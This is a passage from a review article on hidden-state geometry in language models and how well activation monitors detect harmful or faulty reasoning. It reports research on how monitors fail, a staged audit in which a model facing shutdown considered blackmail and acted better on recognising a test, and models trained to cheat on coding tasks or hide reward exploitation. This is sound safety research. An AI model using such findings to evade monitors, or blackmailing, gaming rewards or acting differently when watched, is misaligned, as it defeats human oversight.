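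Nearest-neighbour methods can produce a similar error. In a space with very many dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular, so two states n steps apart are about √n step-lengths apart. The 20 nearest neighbours of a state are then the ten before it and the ten after it, at distances from 1 to √10. The maximum-likelihood formula gives about 2.4 dimensions for these distances. Time-series researchers often avoid this error by ignoring neighbours that are close in time, but Ma and colleagues do not describe doing so.

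How far this undermines the measurements depends on whether hidden states move like a random walk. Anderson's data suggest that they do not, at least from token to token in the last layer. The average cosine between consecutive steps was about −0.4 in every domain. A random walk would give zero, while states drawn independently around a fixed average would give −0.5, because a step away from the average tends to be followed by a step back. The measured value is therefore close to what independent states would produce, though Anderson interprets it as a universal oscillation in transformer reasoning.

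A random walk is a more serious alternative explanation for how activity changes from layer to layer. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia samples at 64 points through Llama 3.1 8B. Each unit's activation at one point typically correlated above 0.8 with its activation at the next, even in the earliest layers. They found that the state follows a curved path in two dimensions and that later layers need fewer components. A random walk would also give a curved path. They also fitted one set of components to all the layers together, so the later layers, which have larger activations, would have influenced the components most.

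The controls in these studies do not rule out this explanation:

- **Ma and colleagues** shuffled the order of the tokens and recalculated the dimension and the volume. But neither formula uses the order, so shuffling the recorded states cannot change the result. They also repeated the analysis on shortened answers, which tests for an effect of length but not of drift.
- **Fernando and Guitchounts** shuffled the layers to test a different finding, that individual units trace loops when their activation is plotted against its rate of change. They describe no such control for the principal components.
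- **Chun and colleagues** largely avoid the problem, because their dimension estimates compare different expressions at the same step instead of successive states along one path.

A better control would simulate random paths with the same number of steps and the same step sizes as the real ones, then apply the same analysis to both. Fernando and Guitchounts also caution that the low dimension they found may reflect how simple ordinary Wikipedia text is to encode, and that harder reasoning might use more dimensions.

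### Sample size and repeated words

Nearest-neighbour methods need each state to have close neighbours, which in high dimensions takes an impossible number of points. Halving the distance between neighbours takes about 1,000 times as many points in ten dimensions, and about a thousand trillion times as many in fifty. In practice, the nearest neighbours are therefore far away, and the methods underestimate the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer show on artificial data that this error grows drastically with the true dimension.

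Researchers often allow for this error by treating their estimates as lower bounds. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but a comparison between layers or subjects is still unreliable if the error differs between them. The error also makes it surprising that Ma and colleagues, using a nearest-neighbour method, found a vocabulary dimension close to the full width of the model.

The choice of words in a sample can reverse a comparison of dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared states at nouns with states at prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had a higher dimension in almost every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 of each, with 400 examples per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

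This happens because states for the same word cluster together. When each word has 400 examples, a state's 128 nearest neighbours can all come from the same word, so the estimate describes how one word varies with its context. With only four examples per word, nearly all the neighbours come from other words, and the estimate describes the vocabulary instead. The change begins when the number of different words is about the sample size divided by the number of neighbours, which for 10,000 states is 10,000/128, or 78. Osman and colleagues confirmed this rule at six neighbourhood sizes and found the same pattern in other models.

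A chain of thought in mathematics repeats digits and symbols, while one about law uses a more varied vocabulary, so a difference in dimension between the two could come from the words alone. Before attributing the difference to the reasoning, researchers could test this by matching the words at which they record activity, as Osman and colleagues did.

### Rotating the coordinates

Parallel analysis is a common way to decide how many principal components to keep. It shuffles each column of the data separately, which preserves the spread of each column but breaks the relationships between columns. It then keeps the leading components that have more variance in the real data than in nearly all the shuffled versions.

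The result can depend on the choice of axes. Suppose a set of states varies only along one line, with a variance of 2. If the line lies along the first axis, shuffling leaves the variance at 2. The real variance does not exceed the shuffled variance, so the method keeps no components. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees without changing the states, each coordinate has a variance of 1. Shuffling now removes the correlation between the two coordinates, so the shuffled data has a variance of about 1 in every direction. The real data still has a variance of 2 along the line, so the method keeps one component.

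The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in many language models, because a developer can rotate it and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate without changing the model's outputs. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applied five such rotations to each of five small models, using documents from three subject areas. In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of the documents.

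The changes were mostly small, and the median count went from 39 to 37. But Karasan also used the components to judge whether a document contained the evidence needed to answer a question. In the median comparison, 26% of those judgements changed. Repeating the analysis with different random shuffles but no rotation changed none of 1,200 judgements. A monitor built this way could therefore raise different alarms for two copies of a model that behave identically.

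Other methods avoid the problem. Rotation preserves the distances between states and the variance along each principal component, so it does not change the nearest-neighbour estimates, the participation ratio or the 95% count. Karasan tested two alternative scores that are also unaffected by rotation. They stayed the same under rotation to within rounding error, and were about as good as the original score at recognising documents that contained the evidence.

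### Beside the numbers from cortex

The fairest comparison is between studies that used the same formula on one well-defined task. Chun and colleagues measured a participation ratio of about ten for logic puzzles, similar to the 7.1 that Gao and colleagues measured in a monkey reaching in eight directions. But Gao and colleagues averaged over many reaches, which lowers the ratio, while each of the model's states came from a single run. Gao and colleagues could also compare their ratio with the limit set by the task. Without such a limit for logic puzzles, we can't tell whether the ratio of about ten reflects the model or the task.

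Other pairs of numbers look similar but measure different things. Gallego and colleagues' 12 dimensions in motor cortex held about 73% of the variance, so comparing them with Anderson's hundreds of components, which held 95%, would be misleading. Comparing percentages of the ambient dimension is also misleading. Mabrok reports that activity uses only 1% to 3% of a model's width, but the width is a design choice, while the ambient dimension of a brain recording depends on how many neurons the electrodes happened to reach.

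The shapes are easier to compare than the counts. The doughnut formed by grid cells and the circle of dates in a language model both reflect the structure of what they represent, and in both cases researchers had to select the relevant activity before the shape appeared. However, most of the grid-cell modules kept their shape during sleep, whereas the circle of dates became a set of clusters when the prompt contained a different question. The shape in the language model is therefore much weaker evidence of a fixed constraint.

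A weak component in a brain recording may be only random noise, but a language model's hidden states are the same each time it processes the same text, apart from tiny numerical differences. Its weak components are therefore part of what it computed from that text, and discarding them removes real activity even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

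## Interventions in language models: which dimensions the reasoning depends on

To find out which parts of a hidden state an answer depends on, researchers have to change those parts and see whether the answer changes. An accurate probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information, which the model may be using for something else or not using at all. In Chun and colleagues' logic puzzles, for example, a probe could still read the result of a step while the model was working on the next two.

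Researchers use three main interventions. Ablation removes the part of the state that lies along a direction. Steering adds a chosen amount along a direction. A swap exchanges the amounts along two directions. Suppose three coordinates of a state are (4, 1, 7), where the first stands for "spider" and the second for "ant". Ablating "spider" gives (0, 1, 7), steering towards "ant" by 3 gives (4, 4, 7), and swapping the two gives (1, 4, 7).

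Ablation results can be hard to interpret. A wrong answer after an ablation may only mean that the ablation damaged the model, and an unchanged answer may mean that the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere. Successful swaps are more convincing evidence, because random damage is unlikely to produce the correct answer for a different concept.

### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran many of these tests at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

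A transformer's final readout is a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. At a middle layer, many more layers of computation separate the state from those scores. The Jacobian lens replaces all of them with one matrix:

1. The researchers run the model on a text and record its states.
2. For a state h at layer ℓ and position t, they calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the final state at that position and at every later one. This table of derivatives is the Jacobian.
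3. They average the Jacobians over all positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one square matrix per layer, J_ℓ.
4. They multiply this matrix by the unembedding. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token of the vocabulary.

To read a state, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

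The averaging removes effects specific to one context. In a question about legs, a small push along the "spider" direction might raise the score of "8". In most other texts it would not, but it would often make "spider" itself more likely at some point, so the average associates the direction with "spider".

Two older methods also turn hidden states into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, as if every layer used the same coordinates, and its output is mostly noise in earlier layers. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer rather than the steps before it. Swaps along Jacobian-lens directions changed the model's answers much more often than swaps along directions from either older method.

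### A sparse set of directions

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens directions can together span the entire stream. If they do, projecting onto their span discards nothing.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues instead define the J-space by how many directions a state uses at once. It contains every state that is a sum of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative amounts. The J-space is not a subspace, because adding two states in it can give a state outside it. For example, three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, span the whole plane. But if a state may use only one arrow at a time, it has to lie on one of three rays, and adding states from two different rays gives a state that lies on none of them.

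The researchers counted the directions in use by adding lens directions to their reconstruction of a state until another one improved it no more than a random direction would. The median count in the middle layers was about 25. These directions explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. The lens showed meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end, where it began to show the next token instead.

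Twenty-five directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were among the lens's top 25 at any point, even after the researchers pooled all the middle layers. At a single layer, only one or two were. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole set appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet.

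This low dimensionality differs from the kind PCA finds. Only a few directions are active at once, but they change from token to token, so a fixed set of 25 would not be enough for a monitor. The monitor has to keep a direction for every word it might need to detect and check which few are active.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete it, the model has to identify the animal as a spider and recall that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" coordinates at every token position and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

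After the swap, the model gave the number of legs on an ant, so later layers must have used the swapped concept in a further step. The lens is defined by its effect on words, which would explain the model saying "ant" but not giving the number of legs. However, the swap might have changed the answer directly if the "spider" direction contained a little of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer.

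Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A further experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. The researchers used 90 two-step questions and built a probe for each hidden concept without using the lens. For example, to build the probe for China, they averaged the states from varied prompts that implied China without naming it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each probe into a J-space part, made from 25 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

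| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match the new concept |
|---|---|
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The result in the last row explains most of the result in the second. When the researchers changed only the remainder, later layers could compute the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this route, changing the remainder had little effect. So most of the information about the concept lay outside the J-space, but the answer depended mainly on the small part inside it.

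The swaps often failed in another test, in which the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked various questions about it. Only 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer, though doubling their strength raised the total to 101. At the original strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, and swaps between numbers never worked. Failures were most common where the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that the lens does not find.

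### What the model can do without the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning and not just its output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

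The damage was selective across fourteen tasks. The model still classified sentiment, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. It became much worse at translation, analogies, summaries and decoding a simple cipher, and scored well below the unaltered Haiku 4.5 on these.

The result most relevant to monitoring comes from school mathematics problems, where ablating the J-space did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues think the written steps take over work the J-space would otherwise do. If so, monitoring both the J-space and the chain of thought could catch reasoning that shifts from one to the other, but it would miss reasoning that relies on neither.

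Some computations bypass the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a monitor would have read the language correctly each time, including in the continuation task, where the model was not using that representation.

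In another case, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. No numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

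The effect of ablating a concept also depends on the layer. In one experiment, the model read sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Ablating the implied concept in the early J-space layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Testing only whether the model could name the implied concept would not have revealed the role of those layers.

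### The lens in alignment audits

Anthropic's researchers also used the lens to look for reasoning that a model did not write down. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, before it wrote anything, the lens showed the words "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional".

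To find out whether those last words affected the model's behaviour, the researchers ablated the directions for similar words, such as "simulation" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising a test. But in some runs it evidently behaved well because it recognised the test, so the original test made it look safer than it was.

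The lens also picked up signs of deception that researchers had trained into models. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began to answer ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked high in the lens, while almost none appeared for a clean version of the model. Another model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. The researchers knew which words to count because they knew what each model had learned, so detection is harder for an auditor with no particular suspicion.

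In a test closer to that situation, an automated investigator used lens readings from a single layer to judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was computing in six transcripts. It did about as well on four of the transcripts as an investigator using a tool that describes activations in sentences and requires much more compute, and clearly worse on the other two. The reference answers came from that second tool, so the comparison measures agreement between the methods more than accuracy.

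Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. They worry mainly that training could reinforce a misaligned habit until it becomes as automatic as line-wrapping and no longer passes through the J-space. The lens also has one direction per token, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". They built a variant that handles longer words, but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and the variant sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

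Even a perfect list of words would leave out how they fit together. "User", "deceive" and "assistant" could mean that the user is deceiving the assistant or that the assistant is deceiving the user. Some readings also make no sense to the researchers.

Training can also change the J-space. The researchers took partly finished tasks, added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Afterwards the model was more honest in similar tasks even when nobody asked it to reflect. On a test of whether it admitted to an invented software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the directions for ethics-related words raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the new directions caused most of the improvement on that test. On a second test, the ablation undid only part of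 the gain.

### Character counts on a curve

The character count used in line-wrapping may lie outside the J-space. In an earlier Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found the count in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's layer-2 states for each character count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in the 150 averages. In those six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve, with nearby counts next to each other.

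They then tested whether the model used this six-dimensional subspace. Removing it made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. They also took a text whose current line had 42 characters and, within the subspace only, replaced the average state for that count with the average for other counts. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

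A linear probe could also read the count, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The count still lies on a curve rather than a straight line, much as the steps of a spiral staircase wind around the central pole even though height alone identifies each step. The model uses the whole shape of the curve, not just the direction the probe reads. To detect that a line of text is nearly full, some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width, and respond strongly when the two are a certain distance apart.

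The researchers found the six components by averaging the states by character count and then running PCA on the averages. Averaging removed most of the variation unrelated to counting, and they could do it because they knew what to look for. The leading components of the unaveraged states may not include these six dimensions, so a designer without that knowledge might never find them.

### Steering along a curve

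If a representation is curved, steering in a straight line can take the model through states it never normally enters. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They projected the layer 28 states onto 64 principal components, averaged the results for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days and months formed loops, and the letters and ages formed open curves.

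They then moved the state from one answer to another in 50 small steps, either along the curve or straight across. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight path, it tended to jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. On average, outputs on the straight path were 2.8 times as far from the model's ordinary outputs as those along the curve, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions.

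In the reverse test, the researchers chose a smooth sequence of answers and had an optimiser search for states that would produce it. The states it found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, their fit to the curve was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the fits were 0.47 and 0.24.

This creates a problem for the alarms described in the opening section, which flag states far from the average. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, their average is the centre. A Mahalanobis alarm on those two dimensions would therefore give the centre the lowest score, although the model's activity is never there in normal use. An alarm that measured distance to the curve would flag the centre.

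The workspace experiments suggest that the model may also resist such in-between states when they enter at the input. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced a country's name with a numerical blend of two countries. In the early layers, the state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, the state was usually close to one country or the other, even for an equal blend. Activity in the frontal cortex of mice similarly settled on one of two choices after researchers disturbed it.

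Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple. The concept they steered was always the answer itself, at a layer near the end of the model, and they looked only at the next token. They did not steer an intermediate step like the one the spider swap changed. They also knew in advance how days and letters are ordered, but nobody knows the equivalent shape for deception or flattery, or whether one exists.

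### Keeping the work away from the output

Oskin (2026) asks in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* why a transformer's intermediate work is so hard to read with the unembedding. He trained nine small models on web text, each with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, changing only the random seed, and analysed the five that trained successfully. The participation ratio fell to about ten in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Throughout the model, attention's additions to the residual stream were nearly perpendicular to the final prediction, at angles of 75 to 96 degrees.

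Oskin argues that this protects the prediction. Attention computes a list of numbers, called a value, at each position and passes on a weighted average of these values. If the values already contained predictions, averaging would mix one position's next word with another's. He tested this by turning the values slightly towards the output directions. A turn of 10 degrees did 64 times as much damage as a random turn of the same size, and a turn of 20 degrees did 84 times as much. At 40 degrees the ratio dropped to 16, because a random turn was by then also doing serious damage. When he repeated the test without averaging across positions, the difference between turns towards the output directions and random turns almost disappeared.

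He also trained models under different constraints, some of which greatly changed the number of dimensions in use:

| Training | Participation ratio, averaged over the earlier layers | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 26.6% |
| Every layer pushed towards the output directions | 14 | 25.8% |
| Earlier layers kept off them, with a fixed rotation halfway that mixes all coordinates | 54 | 25.7% |
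| The same, with a rotation that only mixes pairs of coordinates | 30 | 26.0% |

The participation ratio varied almost fourfold while accuracy barely changed, so the number of dimensions is a poor guide to how well these models work. The second row also shows a risk of training every layer to be readable in order to make a model easier to monitor. The models in that row reached their answers through enormous contributions from attention and the MLPs that almost cancelled out, and standard benchmarks did not reveal this.

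Oskin compared two ordinary models trained from different seeds, first aligning them by their output directions, which matched fairly well. Their directions for intermediate concepts were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as random directions. So a monitor's directions could be useless in a second copy of the model trained from scratch, even on the same data. However, Oskin also chose a set of axes at random before training and got models to use them with little loss of quality. If this works in large models, developers could give successive models the same axes, making their monitors easier to transfer.

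Whether that condition holds is very uncertain. These models are tiny by current standards and do not write chains of thought, and many of the comparisons rest on fewer than ten training runs.

Oskin's result can be reconciled with the J-space, whose directions are all tied to words. He measured angles to the directions that the last layer uses, whereas the Jacobian lens accounts for what the later layers do to a state. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space's directions are nearly perpendicular to those of the logit lens where the J-space begins, and they move closer over the following layers. A concept can therefore be available for later use in words without yet pushing the model towards any word.

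### Variance, influence and null dimensions

A direction's effect depends on how much the activity varies along it and on how strongly later layers respond to it, but PCA measures only the variation. In the middle of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the next MLP amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. If a direction has a variance of 1 and the next layer amplifies it tenfold, it contributes a variance of 100 to that layer's output. A direction with a variance of 50 that passes through at its original size contributes only 50, yet PCA would rank it higher. Amplification in a real model also depends on what else is in the state, but the example shows how the reasoning could depend mostly on directions that account for a tenth of the variance.

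This is a strong argument against choosing a monitor's dimensions by variance alone. The results from Hawes and Nolan's navigation networks support the same conclusion. Choosing directions by their influence on the model's words, as the Jacobian lens does, would be better for multi-step reasoning. But it would have missed the character count in line-wrapping, which affects the output without appearing in the lens. To catch automatic behaviour as well, a designer would need to intervene on it directly and find the directions that change it.

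Monkeys seem to prepare a reach in output-null dimensions of motor cortex, where activity does not move the arm. Oskin's models similarly assemble concepts in directions that do not affect the unembedding's output, and write the answer late. In both systems, activity with no immediate effect on the output can determine later output.

The null dimensions are easier to identify in a transformer than in cortex. Researchers can calculate exactly which directions do not affect the unembedding's output, whereas they usually have to estimate which patterns of cortical activity move a muscle. Activity in those directions can still matter, because every later layer can read it. A monitor that watched only the directions that determine the next word would miss the preparation, as it would in cortex. The Jacobian lens recovers some of that preparation because it also measures effects on later tokens,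 which is how it could detect the concept of a spider in a sentence that never mentions one.

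## Detection studies: what monitors read from hidden states during reasoning

A monitor is useful if it scores bad reasoning higher than good reasoning. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a harmful answer, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Most reasoning monitors read full activations, often at many layers, and very few studies compare them fairly with monitors that read only a few dimensions.

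### A score at every token

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could use the prompt and the chain of thought to predict a harmful answer before the model wrote it. They used seven open reasoning models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labelled each answer as harmful or safe, so any mistakes it made affect the results.

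Their main probe has four steps:

1. At 12 to 14 layers, a small network converts each token's hidden state into 256 numbers.
2. For each of those numbers, the probe keeps the largest value so far in the text. This is called max-pooling.
3. A weighted sum of the largest values gives one score per layer.
4. A weighted sum of the layer scores gives a probability that the answer will be harmful.

Repeating this after every token gives a sequence of probabilities, which can fall as well as rise because some of the weights are negative.

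For the Llama model, the probe reads 12 layers of 4,096 numbers, or 49,152 numbers per token, so it is not a low-dimensional monitor. The probes have 46 to 86 million parameters. The probe does reduce each layer to 256 numbers, but it learns that reduction from labelled examples instead of choosing it by variance. When the researchers replaced the small networks with linear maps in three of the models, the AUROC fell by only about 0.01.

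Pooling over tokens mattered much more. Averaged over all the models and four kinds of training data, probes that read only the last token had an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for probes that averaged over the tokens and 0.925 for probes that used max-pooling. The max-pooling probe also used a different type of classifier, so the first two figures are the fairest comparison. The last-token score changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. This fits with Chun and colleagues' finding that, in logic puzzles, the result of a step stood out in the activity only briefly.

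The researchers also asked three other language models to predict harm from the written reasoning. These models' AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, below those of most of the pooled probes. But the models did not receive the user's prompt, while the probes had access to information about it through the hidden states. A harmful request is good evidence that a harmful answer may follow, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden states reveal more than the prompt and written reasoning together.

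### The shape of the path

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then described each path with 55 features, such as its average, peak, slope and how often it crossed its average. They used a second classifier to predict harm from these features alone and compared it with the static probe, which uses only the last point on the path.

For each of the seven models, probes were trained on each of four harmfulness datasets and tested on all four, which gave 112 combinations. In the table, one point is 0.01 AUROC.

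| AUROC of the static probe | Combinations | Average gain from path features | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | 21.7 points | 34 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 6.8 points | 27 |
| 0.80 or more | 49 | 0.0 points | 28 |

In 14 of the 49 combinations in the last row, the path features made the monitor significantly worse. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a path classifier that always scored about 0.85 would show the largest gain wherever the static probe did worst. A developer also needs labelled examples of the new data to tell that a static probe has fallen below 0.70, and could use those examples to retrain the probe.

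The researchers looked more closely at what happens when a probe trained on one dataset, WildGuardMix, meets another, Aegis. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Monitor | AUROC on WildGuardMix's test set | AUROC on Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Static probe | 0.918 | 0.659 |
| Path features, classifier trained on WildGuardMix | 0.964 | 0.816 |
| Path features, classifier trained on Aegis | 0.918 | 0.897 |

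The path features appear to recover much of what the static probe loses on Aegis, but most of the improvement in the second row comes from the two Gemma models. Their static probes scored 0.307 and 0.462, so they ranked safe answers above harmful ones more often than not. For the other five models, the average rose only from 0.769 to 0.816.

The path classifier also had better labels. It learned from what each model did, while the static probe learned from labelled conversations that came with the dataset. On WildGuardMix's test set, path features raised the AUROC for the smaller Gemma model from 0.862 to 0.976, but training the static probe on the model's own labelled answers raised it to 0.963. For the larger Gemma model, path features raised it from 0.817 to 0.961, and better labels raised it to 0.934. Better labels alone therefore produced most of the gain for these two models, and the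 same may be true on Aegis.

### Safe reasoning before a harmful answer

Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In one such mismatch, a user asked for ideas for prank calls. The model planned to suggest only harmless ones, then suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker in an emergency. This looks more like poor judgement than concealment, so a mismatch does not always mean the model hid its intentions.

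The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 5% of safe answers. Of 508 mismatched cases, the static probe caught 38.4% and the path classifier caught 42.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both missed more than half of these cases, which a reader of the chain of thought would probably miss too.

False alarms make such a monitor harder to use. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were mismatched cases and the rest were safe, it would catch about 40 of the 100 and raise about 495 false alarms.

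### Wrong answers and wrong steps

Predicting mathematical errors was harder than predicting harm. The static probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH (competition problems) and from 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K (school problems). When the researchers trained the path classifier on six categories of MATH problem and tested it on the seventh, it beat the static probe by 6.3 points on average. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it did not improve on the static probe for the five Llama and Qwen models. It helped the Gemma models a great deal on GSM8K, where their static probes were weakest.

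The monitor predicted mathematical errors about as well from the first 5% of the chain of thought as from the whole text, with average AUROCs of 0.857 and 0.842. For harmfulness, the AUROC rose from 0.906 to 0.944 as the monitor was given more of the text. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that faulty mathematical reasoning is unstable from the start. A simpler explanation is that the monitor detects how difficult the problem is. The median chain of thought in mathematics had 799 tokens, so 5% is about 40 tokens, and few models will have made their decisive mistake by then.

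Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated these possibilities by locating where each solution went wrong. They took incorrect solutions to hard mathematics problems from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then restarted the model from many points in each solution and let it finish several times. If the model sometimes reached the right answer from one point but almost never from later ones, the step in between had ruined the solution. In other cases the model almost never succeeded even from the beginning, or could still succeed from a point near the end.

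A probe trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Most of the probe's performance could therefore be matched without hidden states.

The probe also did worst on solutions ruined by a single step, where a monitor could help most. For the larger model, it judged 81% of these solutions to be probably correct, compared with 47% of those the model could still have rescued near the end. A second probe, which read the same hidden states but was trained differently, ranked the two groups in the opposite order. This shows that the hidden states contained the information and that the first probe's training had not made use of it.

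Finding the step that ruined a solution was even harder. Because these steps tend to come late, Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through a solution. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step failed to beat this rule in all ten runs. Averaging the predictions of several probes beat it under one of two training settings. The labels came from only 4 to 16 restarts at each point, so they may have been too noisy to reveal a modest signal.

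### Distance from correct reasoning

An alarm for unusual states can also use correct reasoning as its reference. In *REMA*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) averaged each answer's hidden states over all its tokens, which gave one point per answer at each layer. They then measured how far each answer, correct or wrong, was from its five nearest correct neighbours.

Wrong answers were 21% to 73% further away, on average, in all 27 combinations of model and task. The researchers describe correct reasoning as lying on a low-dimensional manifold, but they measured these distances in the full activation space. They also found a low intrinsic dimension for both correct and wrong answers.

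A difference between two averages does not tell us how well a monitor would work. That also depends on how widely the scores vary. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the two centres are d′ standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 appears because the AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference varies more than either score alone. A d′ of 1 gives 0.76, a d′ of 2 gives 0.92 and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98.

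A rough conversion of Li and colleagues' published statistics on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, gives a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.6 for the five models, or an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. These are averages over the layers, so the best layer may do better. An AUROC can make a monitor seem better than it is. A monitor with a d′ of 1.4 has an AUROC of 0.84, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it would catch only 40% of positive cases. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' monitors caught about the same share of the mismatched cases.

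Another problem is that Li and colleagues labeled an answer wrong unless its text matched the reference answer exactly. By that standard, Qwen3 4B solved only 22% of the school problems in GSM8K. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.5% for the same model on harder competition problems. Many of the "wrong" answers were therefore probably correct but in an unexpected format, so the distances may partly measure formatting.

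Difficulty could also explain the distances, because models make more mistakes on hard questions, which may produce different hidden states whether or not the answer is right. Subhnil and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing solutions to the same problem. For 76 solutions that failed because of a single step, they measured how far each step's state was from the states in correct solutions. At every layer they tested, this distance picked out the faulty step about as well as chance (AUROC near 0.5).

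### Choosing directions with labels

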